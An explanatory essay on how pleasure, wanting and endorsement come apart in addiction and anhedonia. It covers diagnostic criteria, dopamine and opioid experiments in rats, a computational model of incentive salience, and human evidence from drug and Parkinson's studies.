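# Addiction and anhedonia: how pleasure and goal pursuit come apart

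## What are pleasure, wanting and endorsement, and how can they separate?

Addiction is a pattern of drug use, or of some other rewarding activity, that continues despite serious harm to the person. Anhedonia, one of the main symptoms of depression, is reduced interest in activities or reduced pleasure from them. Both conditions bear on the old question in psychology and philosophy of whether people pursue things for pleasure. Enjoying something, feeling drawn to it and thinking it worth having mostly go together in ordinary life, but in addiction and anhedonia they can occur separately.

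Marta and Daniel are invented examples. Marta has used cocaine for six years and has sincerely decided to quit. She has told her sister and deleted her dealer's number. On a Friday evening she passes the bar where she used to buy, feels a strong urge to use, and within an hour has taken the drug. It gives her little pleasure, as she knew beforehand. Daniel is depressed and has a four-year-old daughter. He gets up at six, makes her breakfast, reads her the book she asks for and walks her to nursery. He enjoys none of this, but if someone offered to take over her care permanently, he would refuse and could explain why.

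### The terms

Liking is the pleasure reaction to receiving a reward. Marta gets little of it from the cocaine, and Daniel gets none from the book. A person may report the reaction, or an observer may infer it from behaviour, as parents do when they watch a baby's face after a first taste of something sweet. These two kinds of evidence can conflict. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, by the psychologist Kent Berridge (2018), uses "liking" in quotation marks for the underlying reaction, which Berridge thinks can occur without awareness, and liking without the marks for the conscious feeling. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, whom Berridge disputes at length, doesn't accept that split. He holds that an emotion is a subjective feeling and that verbal reports are the best evidence of one.

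Wanting, in the narrow sense that matters for addiction, is a pull toward a reward or something that signals it, and is technically called incentive salience. The pull tends to come in bursts, triggered by a cue or a vivid mental image, and it makes the cue hard to ignore. Its strength also depends on the person's state. The smell of bread is more attractive to someone who is hungry, and stress or intoxication can strengthen the pull of a drug. Brain systems that use the chemical messenger dopamine produce this kind of wanting, whereas liking has a different basis. A person can want a reward in this sense without believing it is good.

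People do not always feel incentive salience. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, hold that it often gives conscious craving its urgency but can also motivate someone who reports no craving. Craving itself is not a sign of illness. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction* points out that people crave food when they fast and company when they are isolated. Craving in addiction differs because it outlasts the deprivation and crowds out other rewards.

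Marta also wants to stop, but this is a different kind of wanting. It is a considered desire, which rests on beliefs about the outcome and can guide planning. Psychologists call it cognitive desire. It led Marta to delete the number, and it leads Daniel to set his alarm. Berridge and Robinson's *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* illustrates the difference with a case much like Marta's, in which a recovering addict sincerely wants to abstain but meets a drug cue and relapses. The paper adds that the pull and the considered desire are usually directed at the same outcome, and that the pull makes the desire urgent. A plan with no pull behind it may therefore be hard to start, even when there are good reasons for it.

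Endorsement means approving, on reflection, of acting on a desire or goal. It differs from considered desire, though the two are easy to confuse because people mostly approve of what they plan. A man can plan a revenge in detail, with accurate beliefs about what it would achieve, and still wish he did not want it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of free will on this capacity to endorse some of one's desires and reject others. Marta endorses her desire to stop and rejects the pull toward the drug. Daniel endorses looking after his daughter.

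Action, or what a person does, is a poor guide to pleasure, wanting and endorsement. Marta and Daniel both go to some trouble for something that gives them little or no pleasure. Someone watching them could not tell that Marta is acting against her own judgement and Daniel is acting on his.

Liking, wanting and endorsement can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. None of them requires an illness.

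| Liked? | Wanted (a pull)? | Endorsed? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A hungry person sits down to a good dinner they had planned |
| Yes | Yes | No | Someone who has resolved to stop eating crisps at night eats them and enjoys them |
| Yes | No | Yes | A walk that someone thinks worthwhile, feels no urge to take, and enjoys once outside |
| Yes | No | No | A cruel joke, overheard by chance, that makes someone laugh against their principles |
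| No | Yes | Yes | A collector approves of the hobby, chases the last item in the set, and feels flat when it arrives |
| No | Yes | No | Someone checks their phone for the tenth time in an hour, bored by it and wishing they would stop |
| No | No | Yes | Filling in a tax return |
| No | No | No | A neighbour's car alarm at three in the morning |

Marta is like the phone-checker, or like the person eating crisps if she still enjoys the cocaine more than she admits. Daniel seems like the person with the tax return, but he may be closer to the collector if he still feels drawn to his daughter's voice. Answering yes or no is a simplification, because pleasure, wanting and endorsement all come in degrees, and wanting can rise and fade within minutes.

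### The diagnoses

Marta and Daniel are examples chosen for convenience, and their features aren't necessarily part of the diagnoses. The standard American definitions are in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), whose current version, DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes how a committee has begun planning the manual's future, but the committee's papers are proposals.

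The manual's term for addiction to a drug is substance use disorder. The diagnosis requires a harmful pattern of use that meets at least two of eleven criteria within twelve months. UCSF's *What is Substance Use Disorder*, a plain-language version from the University of California, San Francisco, sorts the criteria into groups:

- Impaired control: using more, or for longer, than intended; wanting to cut down and failing; spending a lot of time on using and recovering; craving.
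- Social impairment: neglecting responsibilities; using despite trouble with family or friends; giving up activities that once mattered.
- Risky use: using in dangerous situations; continuing although the drug harms one's physical or mental health.
- Pharmacological signs: tolerance, which means needing more of the drug for the same effect; withdrawal symptoms as the drug wears off.

Two or three criteria make the disorder mild, four or five moderate, and six or more severe.

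The eleven criteria do not include loss of pleasure in the drug. Tolerance comes closest, but a person who needs a larger dose to get the same effect may simply take it. Conflict with one's own goals is not required either. The wish to cut down is only one criterion, so a heavy drinker who has built up tolerance and neglects their job can qualify without ever having wanted to stop. *Controversies in Assessment, Diagnosis, and Treatment of Kratom Use Disorder* notes that no single criterion is necessary or sufficient, and that the criteria include almost nothing about why people take the drug, apart from avoiding withdrawal. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, is similar. According to *Neurobiological Mechanisms of Action of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, it defines dependence by impaired control, priority of the drug over other activities and continued use despite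 harm.

For depression, the central diagnosis is the major depressive episode. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) lists nine symptoms, of which a person must have at least five during the same two weeks, as a change from how they were before:

1. depressed mood
2. markedly diminished interest or pleasure in all, or almost all, activities
3. a marked change in weight or appetite
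4. sleeping too little or too much
5. agitation or slowing that other people can see
6. fatigue or loss of energy
7. feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
8. trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide, or a suicide attempt

At least one of the five symptoms must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment and must not result from a substance or another medical condition.

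Because either of those two symptoms will do, a clinician can diagnose depression on low mood alone, plus four of the others, in someone who still enjoys their dinner. Counting makes the room for this plain. There are 227 combinations of the nine symptoms that satisfy the rule, and 64 of them leave out loss of interest or pleasure. (These are combinations and not patients, so the figures give no idea how common such cases are.)

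The second symptom can be a loss of interest or a loss of pleasure, and either counts as anhedonia. Someone who looks forward to nothing but still enjoys a meal while eating it has lost interest, while someone who goes to choir practice keen to sing but gets nothing from it has lost pleasure. Beames, Uyttebroek and colleagues (2025), in *Using the experience sampling methodology to measure anhedonia and its correlates*, distinguish anticipatory anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure in looking forward to something, from consummatory anhedonia, a reduced ability to enjoy it at the time. They add that clinicians find anhedonia not only in depression but also in bipolar, schizophrenia-spectrum and anxiety disorders and in post-traumatic stress disorder.

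Beames and colleagues liken anticipatory anhedonia to a loss of wanting and consummatory anhedonia to a loss of liking. The comparison with liking is fairly close, but the one with wanting is loose, because looking forward to something like a holiday is itself pleasant, and because their description of anticipatory anhedonia includes trouble imagining future pleasures as well as low motivation to seek them. A high questionnaire score for anticipatory anhedonia could therefore reflect weaker wanting or more trouble imagining rewards, and the questionnaire may not distinguish the two.

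### Two kinds of hedonism

Psychological hedonism, a claim about motivation, is easy to confuse with hedonism about well-being, a claim about value. Psychological hedonism holds that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain. They can still desire money, children and justice, as long as they desire these for the pleasure they expect or the pain they hope to avoid. Hedonism about well-being holds that only pleasure is good, and only pain bad, for the person who has it. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), a workshop paper, the philosopher Roger Crisp defends hedonism about well-being and notes that it is consistent with people having goals other than pleasure.

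Psychological hedonism and hedonism about well-being can each be true without the other, as Daniel's mornings show. Suppose his only ultimate motive for making breakfast is to escape the guilt he would feel if he stayed in bed, and that everyone's motives are like this. Then psychological hedonism is true. But hedonism about well-being is still false if being close to his daughter is good for him apart from anything he feels. Now suppose he cares about her for her own sake, so psychological hedonism is false. His life might still go well for him only to the extent that it is pleasant, in which case mornings he doesn't enjoy don't benefit him, even if they benefit her.

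Someone who finds that last verdict hard to believe may prefer a desire theory of well-being, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they desire, or that certain kinds of their desires are satisfied. On this theory, Daniel's mornings can be good for him even if he doesn't enjoy them. Marta's case is harder for the theory because she also gets something she wants, and its defenders have to decide whether a desire she rejects counts.

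The pleasures of eating well, walking in the country and listening to music seem to have no single sensation in common. Crisp therefore favours defining a pleasure as an experience that a person desires, while having it, because of how it feels. This definition still allows liking without wanting, because the desire is for the experience already under way. A person who enjoys a passing whiff of scent, an example Crisp borrows from the philosopher Justin Gosling, desires that whiff just as it is. They may have felt no pull toward it beforehand, and the thought of lingering over it might make them sick.

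### What a dissociation can show

A dissociation is a case in which one of two processes changes while the other does not. A single dissociation shows this in only one direction, so it does not establish that the two processes depend on separate mechanisms. If a lamp and a radio share a battery, the lamp may dim as the battery runs down while the radio plays on, because the lamp needs more current. Similarly, a drug that lowered wanting but not liking might be acting on something that both depend on, with wanting the more sensitive of the two. Or liking might also have changed, but the measure was too crude to detect it.

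A double dissociation shows that each of two processes can fail while the other keeps working. Suppose that in another lantern of the same make, the radio stops working while the lamp stays bright. A weak battery cannot also explain this fault, so the radio must depend on something that the lamp does not need. But the lamp and radio still share a battery. Even a double dissociation shows only that two processes differ somewhere in their machinery, and they may share much of the rest.

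In Marta's addiction, incentive salience exceeds liking, while in Daniel's depression, a considered desire that he endorses survives the loss of liking. Both can be called "pursuit", but they are different things, so the two cases do not form a double dissociation between pleasure and pursuit.

People with addiction and people with depression differ in their drug exposure, medication, sleep and often their circumstances. The rewards in question also differ, cocaine in one case and a child's company in the other. Any of these differences could produce a contrast that looks like a separation between liking and wanting. Many people also have both conditions. The diagnoses are so broad that two people with mild substance use disorder may have no criterion in common, and two people in a depressive episode may share only one symptom.

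A controlled manipulation removes most of these difficulties. The researcher offers the same people the same reward, changes one thing, such as the activity of dopamine, randomizes the order of the drug and the placebo, and measures liking and wanting each time. If wanting falls while liking stays the same, differences between patients' histories cannot explain the result, because each person is compared with themselves. However, drugs seldom act on only one process, and drinking a milkshake in a laboratory is far less consequential than using cocaine for six years. Still, for testing whether liking and wanting depend on the same process, one careful manipulation is better evidence than a comparison of two groups of patients. Researchers need to study patients to learn how far any such separation extends into people's lives.

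## How does the brain produce wanting without liking?

In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, noticed that a rat with an electrode in its brain kept returning to the part of an open enclosure where he had last sent a burst of current through the electrode. He then repeated the quarter-second bursts only when the rat was there, according to the National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of Olds. Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, next gave rats a lever that switched on the current. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that the current worked as a reward. Rats pressed the lever repeatedly, even though it gave them no food or water. In a later survey of 76 points in the brain, rats repeatedly stimulated 36 of them and avoided stimulating 11.

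Many psychologists of the time believed that rewards work by relieving a need such as hunger. These rats worked for the current even though it relieved no need. Olds later wrote that many researchers considered the stimulated regions "central counterparts of the positive factors and good things of life". The popular name for them was pleasure centres.

Many of these points lie along the mesolimbic pathway, a bundle of dopamine neurons that runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, deep in the front of the brain. Cocaine and amphetamine raise dopamine there, and animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stop working for food. Robinson and Berridge recall that by the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure signal, and that they themselves agreed at first.

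But pressing a lever, like Marta's drug use, doesn't prove enjoyment. The rat might press because the current feels good, or because each burst makes the lever more attractive and so prompts another press.

### Measuring liking by taste

To choose between these explanations, researchers need a measure of liking that does not depend on what an animal will work for, such as the taste-reactivity test. Experimenters run a little liquid into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, film the rat, and count its reactions in the slowed-down footage. Sweet liquids make rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws, while bitter ones make them gape and shake their heads. Human babies, monkeys and apes make similar faces. Researchers can use the test to detect liking even in an animal that wants nothing, because the animal doesn't have to approach or choose the liquid.

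Berridge and his colleagues expected drugs that block dopamine receptors to weaken the liking reactions to sugar, but the reactions did not change. They then used a toxin to destroy almost all the dopamine neurons that supply the accumbens and the neighbouring dorsal striatum. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in these regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when the experimenters put sugar solution in the rats' mouths, they showed normal liking reactions.

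Two further results suggest that the rats' reactions still reflected liking and were not just a fixed reflex left by the toxin. After the rats were trained to have an aversion to the sweet taste, they gaped at it. And when the experimenters gave them a drug that makes food more palatable without acting through dopamine, their liking reactions to a different sweet taste increased. Liking could therefore rise even in animals that pursued nothing. This comes close to a double dissociation between liking and wanting, although wanting in these rats was already about as low as it could go.

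Raising dopamine increases wanting but has little effect on liking. Robinson and Berridge report that stimulating the mesolimbic system made rats pursue and eat more food but did not increase their liking reactions to it. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues tested mutant mice with about 70 per cent more dopamine than normal in the spaces between their neurons. The mice ran to a sweet reward more directly and with fewer pauses than ordinary mice, but showed no more liking when they tasted it.

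### Small sites that raise liking

The best candidates for producing liking are opioids, morphine-like chemicals made by the brain, which act at a few small sites. Peciña and Berridge mapped one of these sites in 2005 by injecting tiny amounts of an opioid drug at many points in the inner part of the rat's accumbens. At a site near the front, about a cubic millimetre in volume, the drug strongly increased liking reactions to sugar. At most other points it made the rats eat more without increasing liking. Researchers call the front site a hedonic hotspot. Anandamide, a natural chemical that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, also increases liking there. Another hotspot lies in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the accumbens.

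Berridge and Robinson contrast these small, fragile systems with the large, robust ones that produce wanting. The difference in size may help explain why intense wanting is easier to produce than intense pleasure. The map also shows that an opioid's effect depends on where it acts. Opioids increased eating at many points where they did not increase liking, so the division is not simply dopamine for wanting and opioids for liking.

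### The salt experiment

These experiments separate wanting from liking, but wanting might still depend on learning. A cue might attract an animal only as much as past rewards have taught it to. The neuroscientist Roy Wise argued in 2012 that past rewards establish current cravings. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge tested this idea with a cue that had only ever predicted something disgusting.

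Researchers trained twelve rats in a chamber with three retractable levers. One lever came out of the wall with a sound, such as a tone, just before a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever in the opposite wall, with a different sound, predicted sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect on what arrived. After at least fifty pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

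The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the hormonal signals of sodium deficiency. By the next day the rats had a strong appetite for salt, which none of them had ever experienced. The levers now came out without any liquid, so the rats could not discover that salt had become pleasant.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they kept ignoring the third lever, so salt need had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers in general.

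The rats tasted the salt again only afterwards. Their liking reactions to it were forty times as frequent as on any previous day, and their disgust reactions fell by more than half. Several days later, with their sodium restored, they encountered the lever without the salt once more and found it partly repulsive again.

The rats were attracted to the lever before they had ever liked the salt. This separates wanting from learned value but not from liking, because liking changed too. Towards the end of the lever's presentation, over 80 per cent of the rats responded to the lever itself with tongue protrusions and paw licks, which are signs of liking. The evidence that wanting can rise without liking has to come from the dopamine experiments.

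Dopamine's role in the salt result is less clear than the behaviour. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. The lever and salt need together raised Fos in the accumbens and in the midbrain region where the mesolimbic dopamine neurons begin, while salt need alone raised it less and in fewer places. These measurements do not show whether dopamine caused the attraction. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens had no effect on salt appetite, although the same drug did affect how much water the rats drank. Dopamine in the accumbens therefore does not seem necessary for seeking salt itself, but dopamine may still matter for attraction to the cue, because these experiments did not use a lever cue like Robinson and Berridge's.

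### A formula for wanting

The standard account of how cues gain value is prediction-error learning, in which an animal adjusts its expectations whenever an outcome is better or worse than expected. Recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys support this account. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* explains that the neurons first respond to an unexpected reward. Once the monkey has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead, and if the reward then fails to arrive, their firing drops below its resting rate. The neurons seem to track how far events differ from expectation rather than the reward itself.

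In the mathematical version, temporal-difference learning, a cue's value is the total reward that the animal can expect from that moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(sₜ) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, such as the sight of a lever. V is its learned value, rₜ is the reward tied to that situation, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how steeply later rewards are discounted. When something happens, the animal compares it with its estimate:

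δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The prediction error δₜ (delta) is positive when things go better than expected. The animal then adds a fraction α (alpha, the learning rate) of the error to its old estimate.

An earlier model of incentive salience had simply equated a cue's pull with V. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, instead compute the pull afresh each time the cue appears:

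Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Ṽ is the incentive salience of the cue. The new quantity, κ (kappa), is a positive number that stands for the current state of the body and brain, including hunger, salt need and the effects of drugs. The function r̃ adjusts the learned reward value rₜ for that state, and it can take two forms:

- Multiplicative: r̃ = κ × rₜ. This suits changes in strength, as when hunger makes a good food more attractive.
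- Additive: r̃ = rₜ + log κ. This suits changes of direction, as when something repulsive becomes attractive.

When κ is 1, both forms leave the learned value unchanged. A κ above 1 strengthens wanting for a reward, and a κ below 1 weakens it. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt affects salt cues but not sugar cues.

The salt experiment requires the additive form. In this invented example, the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and the sugar lever has a learned value of +2. The logarithm is natural, and the last term of the formula is zero because nothing after the taste matters.

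| State of the rat | κ for salt | log κ | Pull of the salt lever | Pull of the sugar lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, after training | 1 | 0 | −2 + 0 = −2 | +2 |
| In salt need, first sight of the lever | 20 | about 3 | −2 + 3 = +1 | +2 |
| Sodium restored | 1 | 0 | −2 + 0 = −2 | +2 |

Multiplying −2 by 20 would have given −40, making the lever more repulsive. A negative κ would not help either. If three salt solutions have values of −0.5, −1 and −2, multiplying by −1 makes the most unpleasant solution the most attractive, whereas adding 3 gives 2.5, 2 and 1, which keeps the mildest on top.

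A rat that relied on prediction errors would instead have backed away from the salt lever when it first appeared, because its estimate of the lever's value would still have been −2. If it then tasted the salt, now worth +1, after each appearance, with a learning rate of 0.2, its estimate would rise to −1.4, −0.92, −0.54 and −0.23, and pass zero only at the fifth taste. The real rats tasted nothing during the crucial test, so errors could only have moved the estimate towards zero and could never have made the lever attractive.

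The model doesn't fully fit Robinson and Berridge's results. With κ back at 1, the lever should have been as repulsive as before, but the repulsion only partly returned. By then the rats had tasted the salt as pleasant, so their learned value may have risen. Another weakness is that nobody measures κ directly. Researchers infer it from the behaviour it is meant to explain, and choose between adding and multiplying according to whether the value changed direction. Zhang and colleagues call the model a first step and admit that it does not yet determine which cues a given state will favour.

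Other models can produce the same result. An animal that plans ahead could reason that the lever signals salt and that it now needs salt, and Zhang and colleagues accept that such a planner might not have to taste the salt first. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* makes a learning agent's reward depend on bodily need, so salt is worth more to the agent the further its sodium is from the healthy level.

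Rats often fail to reason in this way, which counts against the planning explanation. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for sugar water and then gave them an aversion to it. The rats kept pressing until they had tasted the sugar water again and found that they disliked it. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an online essay, points out that this apparently contradicts the salt result. Robinson and Berridge explain the difference by the cue that the salt rats had in front of them. They think a cue's pull can change as soon as the body does, but an action that depends on remembering how good an outcome was changes only after the rat experiences that outcome again. Zhang and colleagues add that the pull disappears when the cue does, which would be odd if the rat had worked out a new plan.

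### Sensitization

Drugs, like hunger or salt need, can raise κ, and they can do so without raising liking. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that learned to expect one cue, then a second cue, then sugar. In untreated rats, neurons in the ventral pallidum fired most to the first cue, the earliest sign that sugar was coming. In rats that had received repeated large doses of amphetamine and then gone a month without any, firing shifted towards the second cue, the one just before the sugar. A fresh dose of amphetamine had a similar effect, and rats given both treatments showed the largest shift. Firing to the sugar itself did not change.

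The multiplicative form of the formula predicts the shift. If the sugar is worth 10 and γ is 0.9 (invented numbers again), the first cue has a pull of 9 and the second a pull of 10. Doubling κ raises the second to 20 but leaves the first at 9, because no reward comes directly with the first cue. The formula does not explain why the untreated neurons responded more strongly to the first cue. Zhang and colleagues interpret that response as a prediction error signal.

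Amphetamine also changed behaviour in related experiments. Rats first learned to press a lever for sugar and separately learned that a cue predicted sugar. When the cue later came on, they pressed in a burst, even though no sugar followed. Amphetamine injected into the accumbens, or given repeatedly weeks earlier, made these bursts larger. The effect appeared the first time the cue came on, before the rats could learn anything new about the sugar, and faded when the cue went off.

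Repeated doses of a drug produce a lasting increase in its effect, called sensitization, which is the opposite of tolerance. Researchers first measured it by how much rats moved on a given dose of a stimulant, then found that the drug also released more dopamine in sensitized animals. Sensitization is strongest when doses are spaced apart. Individuals differ widely in how easily they sensitize, depending on factors such as genes, sex, hormones and past stress.

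Robinson and Berridge (1993), in *The neural basis of drug craving*, used sensitization to explain addiction. If dopamine produces wanting, repeated use can make a person want the drug more while the pleasure stays level or declines. If it produced pleasure instead, a sensitized user should enjoy each dose more and might get by on less, which is not what happens in addiction.

Sensitization can persist for months or years because it changes how the circuit responds, including by increasing dopamine release and strengthening signals from the cortex to the striatum. These changes remain after the drug has left the body, whereas tolerance and withdrawal fade within days or weeks. A sensitized circuit overreacts to cues rather than being constantly overactive, so wanting can be absent for weeks and then return suddenly. In the formula, Marta's κ can still be high when she passes the bar, even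 after she has learned that cocaine is no longer worth taking.

Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that tolerance and withdrawal can hide sensitization in the first days after someone stops taking a drug. Critics of the theory cite brain scans that detected no dopamine release after heroin in people dependent on it. Robinson and Berridge reply that those people were on methadone and had taken their last dose only a day before, and that such scans detect only large changes. A study of former opioid users who were not dependent did find a rise in dopamine after morphine. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory, so the theory is better supported for cocaine and amphetamine than for heroin.

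### Electrodes in human brains

A few human patients have described what electrical stimulation of the brain feels like. Starting in the 1950s, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in people with psychiatric and neurological illnesses and let some of them stimulate themselves. In 1963 he described a man with narcolepsy who often pressed a button to stimulate his septal area, near the accumbens. The man said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one, and his pressing sometimes became frantic. Another man preferred to stimulate a site in the thalamus, a region deep in the brain that relays signals. The stimulation irritated him, but he felt that he was about to recover a memory and kept trying to bring it back.

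Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, stimulated himself as many as 1,500 times in a session and protested when the staff took the device away. The case is also notorious because Heath was trying to change the man's homosexuality. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported on a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the stimulator's dial. The current gave her erotic sensations, often mixed with anxiety.

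Berridge and others suggest that electrodes like these may have produced intense wanting with modest pleasure. The pressing does seem out of proportion to the pleasure the patients described. But the man with the lost memory had a considered desire to recover it, which explains his pressing without incentive salience, and the man with narcolepsy may have been pressing for a pleasure he expected. B-19 did report pleasure. All these patients were seriously ill, nobody measured their dopamine, and an electrode stimulates every fibre near its tip. The cases show that people will sometimes stimulate their brains compulsively for mixed or unpleasant sensations, but not which process is responsible.

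### Objections

Much of the evidence comes from rats' faces, and there is good reason to doubt that these reflect felt pleasure, because liking reactions can occur in creatures that may feel nothing. Babies born without most of the forebrain still make different faces to sweet and bitter tastes, and so do rats after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem.

Berridge can reply that his claim concerns the underlying reaction rather than the conscious feeling. The facial reactions to sugar and salt are also not fixed, since they change with salt need and after illness, and the forebrain hotspots can strengthen them in an intact brain. They are therefore good evidence of how an animal evaluates a taste, but weaker evidence of how the taste feels, which researchers have to ask people about. In some human studies, treatments that lower dopamine reduced reported wanting but not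 reported liking, which is consistent with the findings in rats.

Dopamine may contribute to learning as well as wanting. The monkey recordings fit this role, and when experimenters used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of reward, the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. Some theories of addiction, such as David Redish's, start from a faulty learning signal. Learning cannot easily explain why amphetamine strengthens the pull of a cue at its first presentation. But a burst of dopamine could both strengthen the cue's present pull and teach the animal to value it more next time, so evidence for learning counts against incentive salience only if we assume that learning is dopamine's only role.

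Dopamine might instead make animals willing to work for rewards without making the rewards more attractive. Rats with little dopamine in the accumbens still have an appetite, but they often stop pressing a lever for a food they prefer and eat plainer food that is free. However, Zhang and colleagues report that amphetamine increased lever pressing only while the sugar cue was present, not during a different cue or between cues. If dopamine simply made every action more vigorous, pressing should have increased throughout the test. A willingness to work that depends so closely on a cue is hard to distinguish from incentive salience, though dopamine may well contribute to effort in other ways too.

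*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects more broadly that wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and that the exceptions often come from artificial interference with dopamine. Toxins, implanted electrodes and injections into the accumbens are all artificial. This is a good reason not to assume that liking and wanting often separate in daily life, but it is a weaker objection to the theory of addiction, because addictive drugs also interfere with dopamine.

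## Do people with addiction still enjoy the drug?

Robinson and Berridge's theory predicts only that the gap between wanting and liking will grow in people with addiction. Liking can stay level, or it can fall for a separate reason such as tolerance. The theory therefore fits both Marta, who barely enjoys cocaine any more, and a man who enjoys it as much as ever but feels a much stronger pull toward it than he used to. Evidence that liking rises in step with wanting would count against the theory.

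Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for the belief that the theory requires liking to fall. A graph in their 1993 paper showed wanting rising and liking falling moderately. They included the decline to accommodate colleagues who had inferred from users' rising doses that the drug was giving them less pleasure. But they warned in the same paper that there was very little objective evidence of tolerance to euphoria. People may also take more because they have become tolerant to a drug's unpleasant effects. For example, a drinker who no longer feels sick after four drinks can have six.

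The prediction applies to only some users. Between 25 and 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and under 4 per cent of people who receive opioids for pain go on to use them problematically. Robinson and Berridge think many people who use drugs never become sensitized, and that they take drugs to fit in, to relieve distress or because they enjoy them.

Wanting also depends on where a person is, so it is easy to miss. Smokers who work as flight attendants typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, then start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. A cocaine user who reports no craving in a hospital scanner may feel strong craving on the way home.

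### Choosing a drug without noticing it

Two experiments with very small doses come closest to showing drug-taking without any pleasure. In 1991 R. J. Lamb and colleagues let former opioid users work for different doses of morphine and recorded how each dose made them feel. According to Robinson and Berridge, the participants worked for a very low dose even though they said it had no effect and must be a placebo, but they did not work for the real placebo. Lamb and colleagues concluded that morphine's reinforcing effects "do not appear to be causally related to drug-liking or euphoria".

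Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin described a similar result with cocaine in 1992. Cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion into a vein. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other delivered a dose of cocaine too low for the users to report any pleasure or arousal, or for the researchers to detect any change in the heart and circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Fischman said they often insisted that they had sampled the two equally.

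Robinson and Berridge interpret both results as wanting without conscious desire or conscious pleasure. But Berridge also holds that liking can occur without awareness. If so, the low doses may have produced a faint, unfelt liking that could have kept people pressing. The experiments show that people can pursue a drug without any pleasure they can report, but not whether unfelt wanting or unfelt liking is responsible.

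They also do not test whether wanting grows as addiction develops. Choosing a trace of cocaine over salt water in a laboratory, when those are the only options, takes much less motivation than going out late at night to find a dealer.

### Lowering and raising dopamine

Researchers have reduced people's wanting, but not their liking, either by blocking dopamine receptors with a drug or by depriving the body of the amino acids from which it makes dopamine. Some of these studies, which Robinson and Berridge cite, used drugs as the reward. In 1997, for example, Lisa Brauer and Harriet de Wit found that a high dose of pimozide, which blocks dopamine receptors, did not block the euphoria that amphetamine produced in healthy volunteers.

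This is good evidence that the pleasure of a drug does not depend heavily on dopamine. It is weaker evidence about addiction, because healthy volunteers have not been through years of drug use. The effect on wanting is also not entirely reliable. Casey and colleagues found no such effect in 2006 when they deprived nicotine-dependent smokers of dopamine's raw materials.

Brain scans of people on opioids also suggest that dopamine doesn't produce the high. Robinson and Berridge note that among the former opioid users whose dopamine rose after morphine, those with larger increases tended to report less of a high.

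Parkinson's disease destroys the neurons that make dopamine, so dopamine falls over years instead of hours. Patients are often apathetic about food and other rewards, but in studies they rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do. Before treatment, they are also less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions.

Treatment with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, can reverse this. According to Robinson and Berridge, up to 45 per cent of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex.

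Some people with Parkinson's disease become compulsive users of L-dopa, a medication that the brain converts into dopamine. They take much more than their doctors prescribe, and some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. Studies have found that their wanting can continue, and even intensify, just after a dose, although doctors at first assumed that they craved L-dopa only as it wore off. These patients do not necessarily like the medication more than other people with Parkinson's do. In a 2006 study by Andrew Evans and colleagues, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released in these patients was related to how compulsively they said they wanted it, but not to how much they liked it.

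Parkinson's patients provide the best human evidence that raising dopamine can cause compulsive wanting, because many of them had no such urges before they started the medication. The evidence about liking concerns only L-dopa itself, and a patient who starts gambling while taking a dopamine agonist may well enjoy the gambling. Parkinson's has also damaged these patients' dopamine systems, so the same drugs might affect other people differently.

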